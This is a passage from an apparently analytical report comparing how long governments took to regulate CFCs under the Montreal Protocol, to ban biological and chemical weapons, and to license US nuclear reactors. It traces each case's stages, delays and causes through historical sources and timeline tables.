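Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, *Nature* published a paper by Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey. They had found that ozone above Antarctica was falling sharply every southern spring.

The evidence could have come out sooner. Instruments at several Antarctic stations recorded a drop in ozone of about 20% in 1981, but none of the research teams there published their results or asked the others whether they had seen it too. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported low readings in 1984, and almost nobody noticed. Andersen and colleagues explain that the scientists most involved in ozone policy had not expected a hole over Antarctica and so were not following the reports from there.

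The 1974 theory implied a gradual thinning across the world, so scientists had reason not to expect ozone to collapse over one continent in one season. The theory had not accounted for the Antarctic winter, when a ring of strong winds traps air over the continent. The air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone very quickly once the sun returns.

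In 1985, nobody had demonstrated that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Farman blamed them with great confidence, but other scientists suggested unusual winds or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the hole to test these explanations. On 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, one aircraft recorded ozone falling just where chlorine monoxide rose. The team announced its first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, a larger scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole.

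### How long each stage took

Formal talks on the protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, after a year of workshops at which officials had discussed costs and possible controls without having to defend a national position. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in Montreal. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, and the first limit, a freeze on CFCs at their 1986 level, applied from 1 July that year.

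| Stage | The Montreal Protocol | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to salience | June 1974 to 1975 | about a year |
| Salience to formal talks | 1975 to 1 December 1986 | about 11½ years |
| Talks to signed text | 1 December 1986 to 16 September 1987 | 9½ months |
| Text to entry into force | 16 September 1987 to 1 January 1989 | 15½ months |
| Entry into force to effective controls | 1 January to 1 July 1989 | 6 months |

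The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years and almost 3 months after the first warning, and for most of that time governments were not negotiating limits. The formal protocol talks took up about 6% of the period. Negotiators had also tried and failed to agree on controls from 1982 to 1985, and including those 38 months raises the share to about 30%.

The second row also leaves out a loss of interest. American lawmakers and regulators were paying attention to ozone by 1975, but their attention had faded by the early 1980s, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Governments committed themselves to trying again in the Vienna resolution of March 1985 and signed the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later.

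### What ended the stall

The discovery of the ozone hole does not easily explain the Montreal Protocol, because governments had signed the Vienna Convention and picked 1987 as their target before the British paper reporting the hole appeared. During the protocol talks, delegates deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could say what was causing it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later denied that it had been the driving force. Many accounts still credit the hole with the agreement. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), an overview from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes governments as "spurred on" by its discovery. The hole may still have had an indirect effect. NASA's pictures of it made an invisible problem easy to grasp, ministers read newspapers, and the possibility that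 CFCs might be causing the hole must have made the chemicals harder to defend.

Another explanation is that the producers changed their minds. For years they had insisted that governments should wait for proof. In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the main American industry group, announced that it would support global limits, and so did DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. UNEP thinks it is impossible to overstate how much these announcements helped.

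CFC producers needed regulation before they could profit from substitutes. In 1987 experts brought together by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would pay that much unless a law forced them to. This contradicts the popular story that DuPont already had profitable substitutes and wanted a ban in order to sell them. The producers' new position must have come partly from a belief that regulation was coming.

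In 1984 the NRDC sued the EPA for failing to use its powers under the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments. The settlement required the agency to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers therefore faced possible limits that would not apply to their competitors in Europe and Japan, whereas a treaty would put everyone under the same rules. This explains better than the other accounts why the companies asked for global limits, and why they did so in 1986. Congress was also considering restrictions on imports from countries that did not act, which gave American diplomats a credible threat.

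The legal deadline is only part of the explanation. President Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to support strong controls. George Shultz, his Secretary of State, recalled telling Reagan that they "should take out an insurance policy", because scientists agreed that the loss of ozone would be catastrophic if it happened. Shultz was speaking more than thirty years later and had reason to remember the episode fondly, but the argument fits what the government did. American law also did not bind Europe. The British producer ICI remained sceptical even after the signing, and European governments had to weigh pressure from voters and the risk of losing export markets.

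The lawsuit and the 1977 amendments best explain the timing. Congress had written the power to regulate into law while people were still worried about spray cans, so it was available when interest returned. The ozone hole probably made a stronger treaty easier to accept. Its effect was much clearer after March 1988, by which time scientists had tied it to CFCs. DuPont announced that month that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

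### A weak treaty that governments could tighten

The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three fire-fighting chemicals called halons. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs by the end of the century and freeze both for the halons. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from production and trade figures without tracking each spray can or refrigerator. Governments could choose how to meet the limits.

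The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, since they had released very little of the CFCs already in the air. It also banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries that still wanted to buy them a reason to join. UNEP says governments never had to enforce this ban.

The 1987 limits were too weak, and UNEP's projections show that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising for decades under them. But the negotiators had planned for new evidence by requiring expert reviews at least every four years and including a simple way to act on the findings.

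For chemicals already on the list, the parties can agree on a lower limit or an earlier deadline at one of their meetings. This change, called an *adjustment*, binds every party without new approval from national parliaments. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, though by 2012 they had never needed to. At first that majority also had to represent at least half of the world's consumption, which favoured the biggest users. Since 1990 it has had to include majorities of both developed and developing countries.

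Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, and this binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties often made both kinds of change at the same meeting:

| Year and place | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | Full phase-out of CFCs and halons by 2000; new limits on two industrial solvents |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Earlier deadlines; new limits on HCFCs (a milder substitute for CFCs) and on the pesticide methyl bromide |
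| 1997, Montreal | Dates for ending the use of methyl bromide; controls on trade in it |
| 1999, Beijing | Limits on the production of HCFCs; one more chemical added |
| 2007, Montreal | Earlier phase-out of HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | Gradual cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Three years after signing a 50% cut in CFCs, governments agreed to phase them out completely. In 1987 negotiators considered halons so essential that they could agree only on a freeze, but in 1992 they gave developed countries until 1994 to stop producing them. Industry had found replacements far faster than it had predicted. The treaty now covers almost a hundred chemicals.

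It also helped that in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries faced in switching. According to IISD, the fund has since supported more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, which no earlier treaty had achieved.

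Ozone is mixed evidence for starting with a framework convention and adding hard limits later, though people often cite it as proof, and governments took the same approach to climate change. The Vienna Convention took more than three years to negotiate and did not restrict a single chemical. It entered into force only in September 1988, a year after the protocol was signed, so its legal authority did not speed up the talks. The delegates did get to know one another and the science. They also left Vienna with a date for trying again, which probably did more for the protocol than anything in the convention itself.

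The adjustment procedure is easier to credit. Without it, governments would have had to ratify each tighter limit separately, which often takes years, and countries that delayed could have kept producing under the old limits. But such a procedure works only if the parties want tighter limits. In this case, substitutes kept improving and the case against CFCs grew stronger with each review.

### What the delay cost

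Willi and colleagues estimated in 2021 what would have happened if governments had acted sooner on the warnings of the 1970s. They used a measure called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, which combines chlorine and bromine according to how much each damages ozone. With faster action, it would return to its 1978 level of about 2,000 parts per trillion about 12 years earlier than scientists now expect, according to the 2025 paper by Andersen and colleagues.

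The estimate is close to the thirteen years that governments took to act, so each year of delay postponed recovery by roughly a year. But it depends on an optimistic view of what was possible. Cheap replacements for CFCs in spray cans existed in 1975, but chemists still had to develop them for refrigerators and electronics. A strict early limit would have been much more expensive for those uses. However, producers had little reason to look for substitutes while no law required them.

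The early boycotts and bans also gained time, because without them emissions would probably have kept growing after 1975. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Andersen and colleagues argue that if the warnings had come even a decade later, the warming effect of ozone-depleting chemicals could have equalled that of carbon dioxide.

### Recovery

Chemical production responded quickly to the treaty. Some companies cut their use of CFCs before it entered into force, and by November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of these chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels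 before the ozone hole.

Ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment. The Antarctic date is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. An update to these forecasts is due at the end of the year, when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its international partners are to publish the full text of *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

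The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Its scientists estimate that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

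Emissions allowed under one of the treaty's original exemptions are now slowing that recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. The parties had begun looking at the problem by 2025, but ending the exemption would mean limiting chemicals that manufacturers still depend on.

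## Biological weapons and the treaty made without verification

The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits that governments could check against production and trade figures. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors or other formal way to verify that the parties are complying. Britain first proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones in August 1968, and governments signed the BWC less than four years later. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, was signed more than 24 years after Britain's proposal. In the meantime, the Soviet Union signed the BWC and secretly violated it on an enormous scale.

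### A ban on use only

In June 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of poison gas and "bacteriological" weapons in war. Germ weapons barely existed then, but the Polish delegation asked to include them as a precaution.

The protocol did not ban making or storing the weapons. Some signatories, including Britain and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to use them in retaliation, as a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1968). In practice they had promised only not to use the weapons first, and a country that plans to retaliate needs a stockpile. Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all later developed biological weapons. Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases during the Second World War.

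Almost 47 years passed between the 1925 ban on use and the 1972 ban on possession. For most of that time, governments discussed banning possession mainly as part of plans for general disarmament, which never came close to adoption. Counting from 1925 slightly overstates the delay, because hardly anyone had yet tried to build a biological weapon.

### Separating germs from gas

On 6 August 1968, five weeks after the signing of the NPT, Britain gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper on "microbiological warfare" (CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists the British records). Diplomats had always treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. The British wanted to deal with biological weapons first because armies had used gas and would be slow to give it up, whereas few generals relied on biological weapons. The minister responsible,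 Fred Mulley, presented a draft treaty and a draft Security Council resolution on 10 July 1969, as he told Parliament (Hansard, 1969).

R. C. Hope-Jones, one of the main drafters, explained the thinking behind the draft in a letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government. Hope-Jones could not imagine the superpowers using germs on each other, since they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide". He was more worried that, if the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, countries without nuclear weapons would turn to germs as a "poor man's bomb", and he thought those countries would not sign a ban unless the superpowers did too.

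Hope-Jones thought proper verification was "out of the question", and Britain preferred an unverified ban to no ban. The owners of a secret factory could destroy the evidence before inspectors arrived. An attack would be harder to hide, because the pattern of disease would probably reveal it. Britain therefore proposed that any alleged attack be investigated impartially, and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto the investigation. Hope-Jones reasoned that governments would be less likely to use biological weapons if they expected to be caught.

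Meselson disagreed about the timing. In his reply from Harvard University (1969), he argued that any new treaty should wait until the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol, which it had signed in 1925. The Americans did not ratify it until 1975, so his advice would have held up the talks for more than five years.

### Nixon's renunciation

The American position was already changing. In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents, shows that Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped two separate programmes together. His department then delayed the review by submitting its contribution late.

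The resulting report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), stressed that chemical and biological weapons differed in law and in military use. It listed several wartime uses of chemical weapons but no known use of biological ones, overlooking Japan's biological attacks in China.

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969, a week after the National Security Council discussed the report. The United States would give up biological weapons completely, limit its research to defence and support the aims of the British draft. It would keep its chemical weapons but promise not to use them first. The first item of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted.

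Nixon was giving up weapons his generals could do without. Germs take days to make anyone ill, wind and sunlight affect them unpredictably, and an epidemic can spread back to the side that started it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Still, American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area. That gave the United States, as a nuclear power, another reason to want a ban, because a cheap weapon that could kill on that scale would help poorer countries more.

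The announcement did not settle the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced them too a few months later. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him with that decision.

### From draft to treaty

The Soviet Union wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and proposed it at the United Nations in 1969. Many neutral countries agreed, fearing that governments would lose interest in banning chemical weapons once they had banned biological ones, which was easier. Britain answered that a separate treaty would be faster, and a newspaper headline of 26 March 1971 reads "Britain Favors Biological War Ban as Quicker". Four days later the Soviet Union gave way and proposed its own draft treaty on biological weapons.

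The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a common text that August. It left out the independent investigation of alleged attacks, which Hope-Jones had considered the main deterrent. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where either superpower could veto an inquiry. Britain at first refused to sponsor the text and, with Canada, proposed changes, but the final treaty still did not provide for independent investigation. It also has no article banning use, because the negotiators left that ban to the Geneva Protocol.

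Governments signed the BWC on 10 April 1972. To take effect, it needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. The US Senate held it up while arguing with the White House over whether another treaty, the Geneva Protocol, covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam.

| Stage | The Biological Weapons Convention | Length |
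|---|---|---|
| Early warning to salience | June 1925 to August 1968 | about 43 years |
| Salience to formal talks | 6 August 1968 to 10 July 1969 | 11 months |
| Talks to signed text | 10 July 1969 to 10 April 1972 | 2 years 9 months |
| Text to entry into force | 10 April 1972 to 26 March 1975 | 2 years 11½ months |
| Entry into force to effective controls | none for the United States, which had already stopped; 1992 at the earliest for the Soviet Union | 0 to 17 years or more |

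### The Soviet violation

Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons work behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so publicly in March 1980. Under the BWC, the Americans could only ask the Soviet Union for an explanation, which they did, or take the matter to the Security Council and face a Soviet veto.

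The meat story lasted for years, and even Meselson found it plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Hope-Jones had been right that the pattern of disease would reveal the source, but the team did not publish its findings until 1994 because outsiders could not investigate freely while the Soviet government was in power.

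*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of arms control treaties, points out that Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but Russia never fully opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors.

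Inspectors might also have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, as the IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. But with a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979, they could at least have gone while the evidence was fresh and tested the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak there.

The unverified ban probably still did some good. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists cannot admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what governments would have built without the treaty. If most armies saw little use for biological weapons, they might not have developed them anyway, so the small number of known programmes is modest evidence that the treaty had an effect.

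### The failed attempt to add inspections

In 1995 the members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to check compliance. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft that required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed.

American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues single out the worry about proprietary information. It was difficult to satisfy both complaints, since visits thorough enough to find a hidden weapons programme would also show foreign inspectors more of a company's methods. Cheating was also hard to detect because a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from one small vial, and the tanks used to make vaccines can also produce anthrax.

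Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification among its seven topics. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, describes its August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm several passages they had already accepted informally. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

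By the end of the month, delegates had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group is to verification. All of the agreement is provisional until the members accept the whole report, and the nearly finished passages on verification concern what future talks might cover and do not create any inspections. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that members remained deeply divided over export controls, because some want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

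The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and has five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree that week, warning that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. If they agree, their report goes to a review conference in 2027. The group's chairman has suggested that this conference put some decisions into effect immediately, because they might otherwise have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that set up the group, expects the process to go back to where it stood in 2021 if the talks fail.

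### The chemical treaty

The BWC committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* includes a proposal for a chemical weapons agreement that Nixon could raise with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, during his visit in 1973. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) twenty years later, on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

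| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| British proposal of August 1968 to signature | 3 years 8 months | 24 years 5 months |
| Signature to entry into force | 2 years 11½ months | 4 years 3½ months |
| Inspections | none | routine inspections, and challenge inspections at another member's request |

The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), modelled on the IAEA. Its inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants and watch governments destroy their stocks. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Inspections have not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators were able to gather evidence against it, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

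### Did verification cause the delay?

The chemical treaty took almost 21 years longer than the biological one, and there is some direct evidence that the demand for inspections caused at least part of the delay. In March 1972, shortly before the signing of the BWC, the Soviet Union offered a chemical treaty on similar terms, without international inspectors. Britain and the United States turned it down, largely because they could not have checked Soviet compliance. They could perhaps have had an unverified ban two decades earlier, though nobody knows whether the US Senate would have accepted one.

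Trager thinks the underlying cause was military value. Governments, he argues, gave the chemical treaty a monitoring system because they considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield, and could do without one for biological weapons because they cared less about them. He makes the point briefly, but the American documents of 1969 support it. While officials were preparing to give up biological weapons, they were discussing how large a chemical stockpile the country needed for retaliation, and whether to tell the West German government about American chemical weapons on its soil. The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987. A country that has already decided to give up a weapon loses little if others cheat, but before it gives up a weapon it values, it will want proof that its rivals have given it up too. So military value and verification are hard to separate,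 because military value created much of the demand for verification.

The size of the civilian chemical industry also slowed the talks. Many ordinary products share ingredients with nerve gas or mustard gas, so negotiators had to decide which factories to inspect and how to protect their trade secrets. Most of this work would have been unnecessary for a treaty without inspections.

The end of the Cold War explains the timing best. For years the Soviet Union would not let foreign inspectors search its territory on demand. It changed its position in August 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the treaty was signed five years and five months later. Some of the text already existed by 1987, so drafting the whole treaty took longer than those five years. Still, the negotiators spent most of the 21 years waiting for a Soviet government that would let inspectors in.

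Better relations were not enough to produce a verified ban on biological weapons. When the protocol talks began in 1995, the Soviet Union had been gone for more than three years and the CWC was available as a model, yet the talks failed. Inspectors can look for and count the many tonnes in a chemical arsenal, but they have nothing comparable to look for with germs. The biotechnology industry had also grown since 1972, and its companies had more secrets to protect. In 1969, Hope-Jones was therefore probably choosing between an unverified treaty and no treaty, since governments still have not agreed on how to verify a biological ban 57 years later.

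## Nuclear power and the licensing of reactors

A country can regulate the reactors within its borders by passing a law, without the consent of rival governments that a treaty needs. The United States did this unusually early. Congress passed its first Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima. A second act, in 1954, let private companies build reactors under licence, three years before the first licensed commercial reactor sent significant power to the grid. Most of the technical rules came later, some important ones only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

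### Two early laws

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while diplomats were discussing the Baruch Plan for international control. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Companies could not use the technology commercially, and secrecy rules kept most technical information from them.

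Congress could pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 quickly because the government already owned the bomb factories and no private nuclear industry existed to lobby against the bill. Officials wanted to go on making weapons and to keep the methods secret from the Soviet Union. Walker and Wellock's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), notes that the act acknowledged peaceful uses only in passing. The act shows how quickly a legislature can take control of a weapon, but it is weak evidence of how quickly one can protect the public from an industrial hazard.

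By 1954 the Cold War was pushing Congress to open nuclear power to private companies. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear electricity first and gain prestige, though forecasters saw no urgent need for it. Companies had told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to secret nuclear data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them that access and let them build and run reactors if they obtained a licence. The licensing requirement was easy to pass because the same act gave the industry the access and permission it wanted.

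The new act left the AEC with three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers.

### A licence in two steps

A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a construction permit, describing the site, the design, the safety features and how it would run the plant. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the application. The commissioners then decided whether there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Once the company had built the plant, the AEC checked that it met every safety requirement before granting an operating licence.

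A company did not need final safety data to start building a reactor. Several designs were competing, and engineers did not yet know how long steel would last inside a reactor or how to limit radiation exposure in a large accident. Two-step licensing allowed construction to begin while research continued, but it also meant that the Atomic Energy Commission would make its final decision after the company had spent most of the money.

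The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote its radiation rules fairly quickly, because it could draw on numerical limits that scientists had been proposing since 1934. It published a draft in 1955, and the rules took effect in 1957. They adopted the limits that a committee of experts already recommended for radiation workers, and allowed members of the public a tenth as much exposure. The AEC had no such standards for reactor design, and judged each application separately.

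Officials also worried about regulating too much. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Fermi 1 was to be a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with fast breeders than with ordinary reactors. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that it had too little information to be sure the plant could operate there safely.

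That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, mentioned while defending his budget before a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's doubts. The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August it voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

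Labour unions challenged the permit in court and won on appeal in 1960. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two, ruling that the AEC could wait until the operating licence stage to make its definitive safety finding. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company had invested millions in a plant, the momentum would be on its side. Collingridge later made a similar argument about technologies that become too expensive to change.

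In 1966 two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted after a problem with the flow of sodium coolant. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, point out that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the plant's protective layers. They are right that stories of a narrow escape for Detroit were exaggerated. But the lack of harm does not answer Douglas's objection, which was about the order of the decisions.

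### Insurance for an accident nobody could price

On 25 March 1957 the AEC sent Congress WASH-740, a study of what a major reactor accident could do. Its worst case was 3,000 deaths and $7 billion in damage, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry, but this was not enough for the nuclear companies. A General Electric executive told Congress that his firm would stop building the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government provided insurance.

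The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, added $500 million of government cover per accident, bringing the total to $560 million. That was 8% of the worst-case damage estimated in WASH-740, though Congress could vote to pay more. The AEC had at first opposed setting a limit because nobody could estimate the damage reliably. Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million, rather arbitrarily in Walker and Wellock's view, to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover.

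Anderson was also angry about Fermi 1, and he used the bill to change how the AEC issued licences. His amendments gave the advisory committee a permanent place in law, made its reports on applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The reforms became law within about a year of the dispute that prompted them, largely because Anderson had attached them to a subsidy.

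### Bigger reactors and missing rules

By 1962 the United States had only 14 power reactors in operation or under construction. Utilities then bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued permits for 28 reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if it loses its cooling water. In a small plant, engineers expected the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. In October 1967 a task force told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the containment might not hold in a large plant. If so, the public's protection would depend on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into the core after a leak.

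The AEC had little experimental evidence that emergency cooling systems worked. It had planned a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from this and similar research to the fast breeder programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core.

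The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, whose core is about 12 feet long, so the result did not prove that the systems would fail. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, because it feared licensing delays and a loss of support for the breeder. It issued interim cooling rules in June 1971. When scientists attacked these as inadequate, it held hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, and then issued a slightly revised final rule. The interim rules came almost four years after the task force's report, and the AEC kept licensing large reactors in the meantime.

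This episode is the best evidence that promoting nuclear power delayed its regulation. Walker and Wellock, who worked for the NRC, add that the AEC's regulatory staff often imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes. That is compatible with the delay, since the staff did not control the research budget.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

After the Fermi 1 dispute, Anderson asked his committee's staff whether a separate agency should handle safety. They advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Congress let the AEC both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power for another 17 years.

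The energy crisis of 1973–74 finally led to the splitting of the AEC. President Nixon wanted a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster, so people who thought the AEC was too slow could support the same bill as those who thought it was too lax. The Energy Reorganization Act became law in October 1974. The NRC opened in January 1975 with responsibility for safety, and another agency took over promoting nuclear energy.

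### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the instruments did not show the operators clearly what was happening, and they reduced its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days, amid confusion about the danger.

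Regulators had spent years preparing for the sudden break of a large pipe and had paid much less attention to small faults made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had compared the reports, much as research stations in Antarctica had failed to compare their ozone readings.

The NRC paused the issuing of operating licences until February 1980. In 1979 it set up an office to study operating records from all plants. It also brought in stricter training and testing for operators and put at least two resident inspectors at each site. Its emergency planning rule of August 1980 required every plant to have an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles. By 1987 the NRC was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978.

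In 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's "promotional philosophy" survived in important offices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Creating a separate regulator had therefore not been enough to change how its staff worked.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | just under a year |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1954 | 9 years |
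| Act of August 1954 | First radiation rules in force, 1957 | 2 to 3 years |
| Act of August 1954 | Interim emergency cooling rules, June 1971 | almost 17 years |
| Act of August 1954 | Separate safety regulator, January 1975 | over 20 years |
| Act of August 1954 | Emergency planning rule, August 1980 | 26 years |

Effective controls began as early as 1957 if requiring a company to get permission to run a reactor counts. Controls for core meltdowns and evacuations took 17 to 26 years from the 1954 act. Congress could not write detailed rules for reactors that nobody had designed, but the early act was still valuable because it let the AEC and NRC impose each new requirement without asking Congress for permission to regulate the industry.

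### Why reactors took longer to license and build

Walker and Wellock report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The two averages may cover different sets of applications.

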